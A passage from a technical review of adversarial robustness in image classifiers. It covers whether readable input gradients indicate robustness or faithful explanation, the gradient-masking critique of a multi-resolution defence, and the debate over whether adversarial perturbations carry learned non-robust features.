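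But sparsity doesn't explain why gradients are recognisable in general. Santurkar and colleagues generated their images with networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and the smoothing that Kaur and colleagues used also protects against $\ell_2$ perturbations. The $\ell_2$-trained networks of Srinivas and colleagues had gradients similar to the score of the data. $\ell_2$ training also gave plausible results for turning horses into zebras and back, where $\ell_\infty$ training failed. This may be because, as in the two-pixel example, the $\ell_2$ penalty preserves the relative strength of each pixel's contribution, while the $\ell_1$ penalty discards the weaker one.

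None of these studies had people compare gradients from networks trained in different norms but with similar accuracy and robustness, so we can't tell how much of the impression of meaning comes from a blank background and how much from the shapes in front of it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse link by training networks directly to have recognisable gradients, and report that this made the networks more robust.

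## Whether a readable gradient explains what the model does

Robust networks usually have readable gradients, but a readable gradient is not reliable evidence that a network is robust or that the gradient faithfully explains what the network does. One defence produced recognisable pictures under attack and still failed against a better attack. Anyone with access to a network can also change the picture in its logit gradients without changing any of its predictions.

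### Training a network to have readable gradients

Ganz and colleagues wanted to know whether readable gradients make a network robust or only accompany robustness. They needed a network with readable gradients that had never trained on attacks, so they added a second term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big) \Big) .$$

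Here $C$ is the number of classes, $z_t$ is the logit of class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a target for that logit's gradient. Penalising large gradients is already a known way to make a network more robust, but the extra term doesn't do this directly because cosine similarity compares only directions.

Nobody knows the correct gradient for a photograph, so the researchers tried four substitutes. Three had the form $g(x,t) = r_t - x$, which points from the current image towards a representative $r_t$ of class $t$. This was either an arbitrary image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image of that class closest to $x$ in a limited sample. The fourth substitute came from a diffusion model, which can estimate both $\nabla \log p(x)$ and $\nabla \log p(x \mid t)$. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the first from the second gives $\nabla \log p(t \mid x)$, the gradient an ideal classifier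 would have. Diffusion models estimate these quantities for noisy images. The researchers chose a medium noise level because the two estimates are almost identical when there is little noise, and their difference depends little on the particular image when there is a lot.

For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave these accuracies:

| Training | Clean images | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8/255 |
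|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target from one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target from the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target from the nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

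Every target made the network far more robust than ordinary training did. The diffusion target came within six points of adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ attack, but it lost more accuracy on clean images. Increasing $\lambda$ made the pictures more recognisable and the network more robust. Adding the same term to adversarial training also helped a little, by 0.91 points against the attack used in training and by 2.24 points for a variant called TRADES.

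The method did best where adversarial training is weakest. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and STL, a dataset of larger photographs, has only 5,000 training images. On STL, the diffusion target gave 65.96% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 61.02% with the diffusion target and 42.99% with $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

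Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains. Networks with masked gradients often keep their accuracy as the attack budget grows, but when Ganz and colleagues doubled the $\ell_2$ budget, the accuracy of the 18-layer network with the diffusion target fell from 55.39% to 30.43%. With a doubled $\ell_\infty$ budget it was 1.92%. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) had also found, in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, that training for interpretable gradients improves robustness.

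It is less clear that readability helped. Subtracting the current image from one arbitrary photograph of a truck gives a ghostly overlay of the two, which hardly shows how the image could become a truck. Yet using this target raised accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack from zero to 46.63%. The simple targets also all barely change direction when the image changes slightly. If $r_t$ is at a distance of 15 from $x$, moving $x$ by 0.5 turns $r_t - x$ by less than two degrees. A network that learned to follow such a target would be nearly linear within the perturbation budget, and its gradient would point along large differences between images. Either property could account for some of the robustness, whether or not a person could recognise anything in the gradient.

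### A defence with readable attacks and masked gradients

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that if attacks on a model typically look interpretable to people, the model will also be robust. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a defence to support it. The defence copies the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise and small random shifts, and gives the whole stack to one network. Additional classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves earlier layers still responding to a dog.

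A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers. Finally, it takes the median or the $k$-th highest value for each class, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the answer. Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best previous model. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to make the defence predict a chosen class, the images came to resemble that class.

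Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking, even though attacks on the defence could draw a cat. Such drawings had looked like good evidence that the gradients were sound, because an attack that could produce them seemed able to follow the loss. They trained the defence with its public code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. When they plotted the loss around an image, they found many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the defence's random choices fixed. They also replaced the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

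Their own attack used known techniques. It averaged the gradient over many random choices and computed it on a copy of the defence that replaced CrossMax with a plain average. With further tuning, the attack reduced accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several points, but not by enough for the original claim to hold.

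They also correct the 4% and 1% reported in the first version of the evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024). Its attack ran in several rounds, and a bug made it measure each round's limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the change had grown to 15.8/255 by the second round and could reach 160/255 after twenty. In Fort's own preliminary tests with the correct limit, a stronger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and published the revised numbers together with results from a second team. Fort's 20% and their 14% don't contradict each other, because they are for different models and attacks, and both are well below 48%.

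Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed an audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, so neither image would count as an adversarial example. But two images chosen for a lecture can't show how often people share a model's mistakes, and a short list of answers makes those mistakes more likely. Only some of the adversarial examples Zhang and colleagues found contained recognisable parts of the new class.

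The attacks were probably readable partly because of the design of the input. The gradient reaches the image through each of the smaller copies, and one pixel of the 4-by-4 copy corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels in the original. The gradient therefore contains broad shapes as well as fine noise, almost regardless of what the network has learned. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable images from attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers with no special protection, when they wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. In that case, the readability came from how the attack represented its changes.

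Scale also matters. Drawing a cat on a blank image takes a long attack with no tight limit on the perturbation, so the attack can follow the broad slope of the loss, whereas accuracy at 8/255 depends on the loss surface close to the image. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss over the defence's randomness, they found a surface that was fairly stable on a large scale but still had small spikes. They also point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which had interpretable gradients but only moderate robustness.

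### Changing the picture without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, attack the link between readability and faithfulness with a property of the softmax function. If we add the same function $k(x)$ to every logit, then

$$\frac{e^{z_c + k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + k}} = \frac{e^{k} e^{z_c}}{e^{k} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c ,$$

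so every predicted probability stays the same at every input. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla k$, and $k$ can be anything.

Suppose a model has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with logits $(2a, 0)$. The probability of the first class is $e^{2a}/(e^{2a}+1)$, which does not depend on $b$, and the gradient of the first logit is $(2, 0)$. Adding $5b$ to both logits makes them $(2a + 5b,\; 5b)$. The factor $e^{5b}$ cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the first logit becomes $(2, 5)$. Someone who ranked the inputs by this gradient would conclude that $b$ matters more than $a$, even though changing $b$ has no effect on the prediction.

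The loss gradient is not affected. If the first class is correct, the formula for the cross-entropy gives

$$\nabla L = p_1 (2, 5) + p_2 (0, 5) - (2, 5) = \big(-2(1 - p_1),\; 0\big),$$

because $p_1 + p_2 = 1$. The original model has the same loss gradient, so FGSM and PGD make the same changes to both versions.

A network can have either robustness or readable logit gradients without the other. If we added the same function, one with a noisy gradient, to every logit of a robust network, its predictions and robustness would stay exactly the same, but its logit gradients would look like static. We could also add a large multiple of $c^\top x$ to every logit of a fragile network, where $c$ is a drawing of a cat. Every logit gradient would then show the cat, for any class and any photograph, and the network would remain fragile. Local linearity doesn't prevent this, because $c^\top x$ is exactly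 linear.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) manipulated VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, in this way. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits were strongly distorted, while those computed from its probabilities stayed the same.

The argument also applies to the simple targets in the experiment by Ganz and colleagues. If the gradient of each class's logit matched $r_t - x$ in both direction and length, the logits would be $r_t^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ plus a constant for each class. The term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The part of the gradient that shows the current image in negative would therefore carry no information about how the network tells the classes apart. The diffusion target avoids this problem because it is the gradient of a log-probability.

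Loss gradients also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, fast ripple to the loss, such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x_i)$ for one pixel $x_i$. This changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative by 10. A local linearity test would detect the ripple, because for a step of 8/255 the altered derivative could predict an extra rise of 0.31, while the ripple can add no more than 0.002. A second weakness is harder to avoid. When a network is very confident, its loss gradient is so small that irregularities from training can dominate it.

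This may be why results in practice don't clearly favour one kind of gradient. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods performed considerably differently with logits than with probabilities, and that using logits tended to locate the relevant area better. The gradient of the difference between two logits should avoid both problems, since any function added to both logits cancels and the difference doesn't flatten out when the network is confident.

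### What logit gradients may show instead

Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients, but it leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't explain why logit gradients often have visible structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also model the images themselves, although the network wasn't trained to do this. If $e^{z_c(x)}$, suitably scaled, is treated as the probability density of images of class $c$, then the logit's gradient is the score of that density, meaning the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the image. Adding a shared function can change which images are likely under this density, but not how the network classifies them.

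To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with an added term that made the implied density fit the real images either better or worse. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients and had a separate classifier label them. The classifier recognised the intended class in 59.47% of images from an ordinary network, 72.75% from one with the better-fitting density and 16.40% from one with the worse-fitting density. The highest rate, 80.07%, came from a network trained with a penalty on the gradient's length instead. The better-fitting networks and those with the gradient penalty also had more readable gradients.

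Another of their experiments casts more doubt on reading a gradient as an explanation. They used each network's gradients to select the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how well an ordinary network still classified the result. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were selected using gradients from the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than using its own. Since the better gradients came from other networks, their advantage probably reflects what they show about the images rather than how the ordinary network reaches its answers.

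### Removing pixels and retraining

Kim and colleagues warned in 2019 that a readable picture may not show what the network does. Two older visualisation methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce sharp outlines, but later analysis showed that they partly reconstruct the input image regardless of the network's decision. Kim and colleagues therefore used a standard other than appearance to measure whether adversarial training improves loss gradients.

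The researchers ranked the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image by the gradient, replaced between 10% and 90% of them with a constant, and trained new networks on the altered images. Without retraining, a network may fail simply because the altered images look unfamiliar. If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked should reduce it only a little. They scored both effects relative to a random ranking.

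The scores generally rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, except for the plain loss gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks were better at identifying important pixels, while those trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones, which fits the blank backgrounds in their gradients. But the networks with the highest scores tended to be the least accurate on ordinary images.

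Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used a more direct comparison. They kept only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and trained a new network on the result, then did the same with the bottom $k$ per cent. Their measure is

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\% .$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful than those with the largest.

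For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that their gradients did worse than random. The result depended on the data. A small network trained on house numbers had positive scores throughout, and one trained on pictures of clothing did about as well as chance. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the training budget. Shah and colleagues used logit gradients in the main experiments but found the same pattern with loss gradients, so a function shared by all logits can't explain why ordinary networks did badly.

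A high score in a retraining test shows that the gradient marks pixels that are informative about the label, but not that the original network relied on them. The new network can use any information left in the image, including pixels that the original network ignored. The shape of the remaining area may also reveal the class. If a gradient traces the outline of a ship, a new network could recognise the ship from the outline alone. To determine what a network uses, researchers need data for which they already know the answer.

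### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, by stacking two square blocks, either of which can be on top. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patterned block changed almost none of their predictions. A ranking of what each prediction depended on should therefore place the digit above the pattern.

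The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks highlighted the digit and left the pattern almost blank. Shah and colleagues call the ordinary networks' failure feature leakage, because the gradients highlight where the digit appears in other images as well as in the current one. When the researchers always put the digit on top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit, as this explanation predicts.

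They prove that leakage can occur in a simpler version of the problem. Each input has $d$ blocks, and one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random, holds the signal that reveals the label. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest margin, the kind training reaches if it converges, whose loss gradient is equally large on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. So the gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never matter, but it doesn't show which block holds the signal in a given input.

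A small example shows why, and how robust training can help. Suppose the signal is a $+1$ or a $-1$ in one of five positions and the others are zero. An ordinary classifier can add up the five values. For the input $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.35 changes the input to $(-0.35, -0.35, 0.65, -0.35, -0.35)$ and the score to $-0.75$, so the prediction flips.

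A robust classifier could ignore values between $-0.35$ and $0.35$ and count only the excess beyond them. After the same attack, the only excess is $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, so the score is still positive. At the original input, the four zeros lie inside the ignored range, so the gradient is $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, which is nonzero only at the signal. In the corresponding experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks with ten inputs. Ordinary networks gave equal weight to all five possible positions, while those trained against attacks of size 0.35 highlighted the one containing the signal. How adversarial training achieves this in deeper networks remains unknown.

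The first classifier's gradient is still correct, since adding a positive value at any of the five positions would raise its score, as the attack demonstrates. But the gradient doesn't show which position produced the score for this input. Multiplying each derivative by its input value does, and gives $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ for both classifiers. Robust training made the gradient a better guide by changing the classifier, so that the positions where a small change matters are also the ones that produced the score. We therefore can't use a robust network's gradient to explain how an ordinary network reached the same prediction.

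An unreadable gradient may be more faithful to the model than a readable one. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) object to explanation methods that smooth away noise in the background. If small changes to the background can alter a network's answer, a smoothed picture leaves out that sensitivity.

### What people have judged

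Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran one of the few experiments with human subjects in this area. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained under a penalty on the length of the loss gradient or a related gradient. Without knowing the original labels, eleven people looked at attacked images of handwritten digits and house numbers and wrote the two most plausible answers a reasonable classifier might give.

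People chose the attack's target class first for 16.4% of the handwritten-digit images made with the penalised network and 2.0% of those made with the ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The share of the network's mistakes that seemed reasonable also rose, from 26.0% to 41.8% for handwritten digits and from 63.3% to 81.5% for house numbers, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the person could see no digit in the image, so some of the increase may not reflect resemblance to the target.

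In written comments, all the participants described clear differences between the penalised network's attacked digits and the others. One said in discussion that the changes to the penalised network's digits felt "more intentional". Ross and Doshi-Velez call this a pilot study and say that a larger one should include adversarial training.

A larger version of the study would still measure only whether attacked images look convincing, because the participants never saw a gradient. To test whether a readable gradient explains what the network does, a study could show people a photograph and its gradient, ask them to predict the network's answer after part of the photograph changes, and compare their predictions with those of people who saw only the photograph.

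## Whether attacks change features the model learned from data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many attacks change patterns that help to classify ordinary images but that people don't notice. Researchers had long treated adversarial examples as defects of the network, caused by too little training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas and colleagues tested their proposal by training new networks on attacked images whose labels look wrong to people. The new networks still learned to classify ordinary images.

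### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a single number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} \, y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

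A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attack can reverse its average link to the label.

Suppose that each input has two values. In class $+1$, the first value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In class $-1$, the means are $-1$ and $-0.1$, with the same standard deviations. The usefulness of the first value is 0.71, and that of the second is 0.89 because it varies so little within each class. An attack of length 0.2 lowers the usefulness of the first value only to 0.57, but lowers that of the second to $-0.89$ because it can move the second value from one class's mean to the other's.

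Ordinary training favours any useful feature. If the values follow Gaussian distributions, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. This classifier is correct on 98.7% of inputs, but on only 9% under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.2.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that in a slightly simplified version of this problem, robust training learns the correct means but replaces the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with

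$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2} ,$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the budget grows. The classifier therefore behaves as if every value were noisier than it is, which matters most for values with little noise. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy falls to 86.4% on clean inputs but rises to 79% under attack.

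The classifier's gradient also changes, because the gradient of a linear score equals its weights. The gradient's cosine similarity with the line between the two class averages rises from 0.12 to 0.77. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this alignment improves for the least favourable class averages, and offer this as a reason why the gradients of robust models look meaningful. In this example, the alignment improves because the classifier relies less on its most useful feature.

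### A training set with only robust features

To find out whether real images contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the features a robust network uses. They first trained a 50-layer network on $\ell_2$ attacks. For each training image $x$, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the altered image the label of $x$. Any feature the robust network didn't use should have stayed as it was in the random image, unrelated to the new label.

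A control set used an ordinary network's activations instead. Its images still looked like the random starting images, so most of the labels seemed wrong. The researchers trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images:

| Training | Clean images | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.25 | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
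| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network can therefore become fairly robust without training on attacks if its training images lack certain features. This is evidence that the training method is not the only cause of adversarial examples, because all the networks except the adversarially trained one were trained the same way.

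The robustness is limited, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.93% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a little below the original figure. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255, accuracy was 12.37%. The result also depends on routine data augmentation, since accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack was only 8.24% without random flips and crops of the training images. Li and colleagues conclude that removing features from the data does not eliminate the vulnerability, because it also comes from the model.

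### Training on attacked images with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment in the paper isolates the perturbations. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and used a 100-step PGD attack to make an ordinary network classify the image as $t$. The $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, a change people would barely notice. They labelled the attacked image $t$, so the training set might contain a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

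One version of the experiment used a random target class for each image. Another used the class after the image's true class in the list, so all the dogs received the same wrong label.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

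Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset. The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones on a test set that other researchers collected later.

This suggests that the perturbations carry class information, because the new network can recognise real cats only if something it learned from the perturbations also appears in real photographs of cats. If the attacked network had an accidental sensitivity to some pattern that occurs in no real photograph, the attack would add that pattern to make a dog count as a cat, and the new network would learn that the pattern means "cat". This knowledge would be useless on the test set, where no cat has the pattern.

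The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. Its training images are consistently labeled as the next class, so a network that relied on their visible contents would assign every test image to the next class. The new network did so for 16.2% of test images and classified 43.7% correctly. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the figures were 65.5% and 5.8%. Those perturbations evidently contained too little information about the target class to outweigh the images' visible contents.

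Networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features, which could also explain why an attack computed on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the attacked images with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the original network.

### Other explanations of the result

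The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, and the researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In one comment, Gabriel Goh showed that robust features can leak into the version with random targets. For example, a feature might be $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero before the attack and 0.1 afterwards, because the attack always shifts the feature towards the new label. A network might learn from this slight correlation.

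Goh's objection probably accounts for some of the 63.3%. With random targets, even perturbations computed on a robust network gave 25.2%, well above chance. But the objection doesn't explain the result with fixed targets. If all cats are labeled "dog" and all dogs "cat", the same feature's agreement with the label goes from $-1$ to $-0.9$, so a model trained on it would still learn the wrong answer.

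Eric Wallace objected that the new network might be copying the old one. A network can learn a surprising amount from another network's mistakes, such as labelling a horse "frog" because the background is green. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment works between different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it copies features, they say, that is their hypothesis. Copied features help on ordinary images only if the original network had learned something useful about those images.

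In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, also published in *Distill*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart. For example, suppose that one pixel is black in every image. Adding a large multiple of this pixel's value to a robust feature makes no difference on real data, but it lets an attacker reverse the feature by changing the pixel. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition allows such cases, but argue that these can't explain the experiment. An attack on this combined feature would change only the useless pixel. The useful part would keep its old value, and the new network would learn to associate that value with the wrong label.

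*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the result by geometry alone. In a simple example, ordinary images lie on a flat sheet, and the decision boundary runs one unit below the cats and one unit above the guacamole. An attack moves each cat down two units, and the experimenter labels it "guacamole". The new network then places its boundary one unit above these attacked images, which is one unit below the original cats. An unaltered cat therefore lies on the "cat" side, even though the downward direction has nothing to do with what cats look like.

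This explanation works when the only classes are cat and guacamole, because any image that isn't guacamole must be a cat. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it would also have to show how the network picks the right one of the remaining nine. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) raises another difficulty. It added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, and networks trained on the result could classify real images even though their training data contained none.

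### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He built an attack to find them by training ten more networks for the same task and changing the PGD step to

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\Big( x - \alpha \big( \nabla_x L(f, x, t) + \tfrac{1}{10} \textstyle\sum_i \nabla_x L(f_i, x, y) \big) \Big) .$$

The first gradient pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class $t$, while the others keep the ten networks $f_i$ predicting the correct answer $y$. If the perturbation contained real features of an aeroplane, the ten networks would presumably respond to them too, so the extra term should remove them and leave only what is specific to $f$.

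Nakkiran compared this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The budgets were 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2.5 for $\ell_2$ attacks.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct answers after relabelled training | Next-class answers after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
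| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack produces adversarial examples that are errors of a single network. It fools the network it targets almost as reliably as PGD does but rarely fools others, and a network trained on its images learns only their visible contents.

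He also constructed a problem that has no non-robust features by any reasonable standard. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier solves it and withstands $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.9 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. An 18-layer network trained on 10,000 such images was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

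Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's errors would not remove the vulnerability. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. This fits their view that attacks transfer when they change features several networks have learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, the overlap between features when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions.

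The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much each kind of feature contributes. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues stress that the relabelled network followed the non-robust features more often than the visible ones. It did in their experiment (43.7% against 16.2%) and, by a smaller margin, with Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ version of PGD. With his $\ell_\infty$ version, the network followed the visible features more often. The network and the budgets also differed, so we can't say which change caused the different results.

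Nakkiran's result limits what one-step attacks can reveal about learned features, because an attack's success is little evidence of what it changed. Of two attacks on the same network with the same budget and nearly the same success rate, one can change a feature that many networks share while the other exploits an error that only that network makes.

### Whether one step is enough to carry class information

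The perturbations in the original relabelling experiment came from 100 gradient steps. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single step can carry enough information for a new network to learn from. They study two-layer networks so wide that the weights barely move during training, and perturbations that consist of one gradient step of length $\epsilon$. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is parallel to

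$$\frac{T}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \, \Phi(x_n, x_k) \, x_k + \xi_n ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $T$ the length of training. For ReLU networks, $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron is active on both images. The remainder $\xi_n$ has a length of order 1, up to logarithms, while the sum can grow like $T\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. After long enough training on high-dimensional data, the perturbation is mostly a blend of all the training images, which it adds for one class and subtracts for the other. It may look like noise because so many images are mixed together.

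A second theorem applies to a new network trained only on the perturbations, with random target labels. The new network classifies an input the same way as the original when both networks' scores favor one class clearly enough and two simplified versions of those scores agree. The theorem holds for any data, but the width must exceed roughly $d^2$, or 9.4 million neurons for CIFAR-10 images. In experiments with Gaussian data, about 100 neurons were enough. Kumano and colleagues also estimate that the perturbation's length must grow like $\sqrt{d}$, whereas in the random networks discussed earlier, a step of roughly constant length is enough to change the answer. A perturbation may therefore have to be larger to train another network than to change the original network's answer.

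The theory in their earlier paper covers nearly perpendicular training images. The decision boundary is then linear, so taking many gradient steps gives the same perturbation as taking one. But the proof limits the budget to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, or about 0.25 for a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, ignoring constants. Their later paper describes this limit as unrealistically tight. In experiments that went beyond the theory, networks trained on mislabelled attacked images reached 77% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 92% on handwritten digits and 54% on pictures of clothing.

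The theorems compare the new network's answers with the original network's, not with the correct labels. They would therefore apply even to a network that had only memorised random labels, like some of those Vardi and colleagues trained. Only accuracy on real test images shows that the perturbations carry something that generalises to new images.

Training a new network on an attack's perturbations is a better test of whether the attack changes learned features than checking whether the attack succeeds. One gradient step also fools the untrained networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied, but a new network trained on perturbations from those networks should learn nothing about cats or dogs.

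### Whether the features help other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues object that being useful for classification is too low a standard for calling a feature real. A network can learn to classify cat images by an arbitrary mark stamped on them, but nobody would call the mark a real feature of cats. They propose that a real feature should also help with other kinds of learning, and they tested three kinds that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered versions of one image similar activations. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion training, it removes noise.

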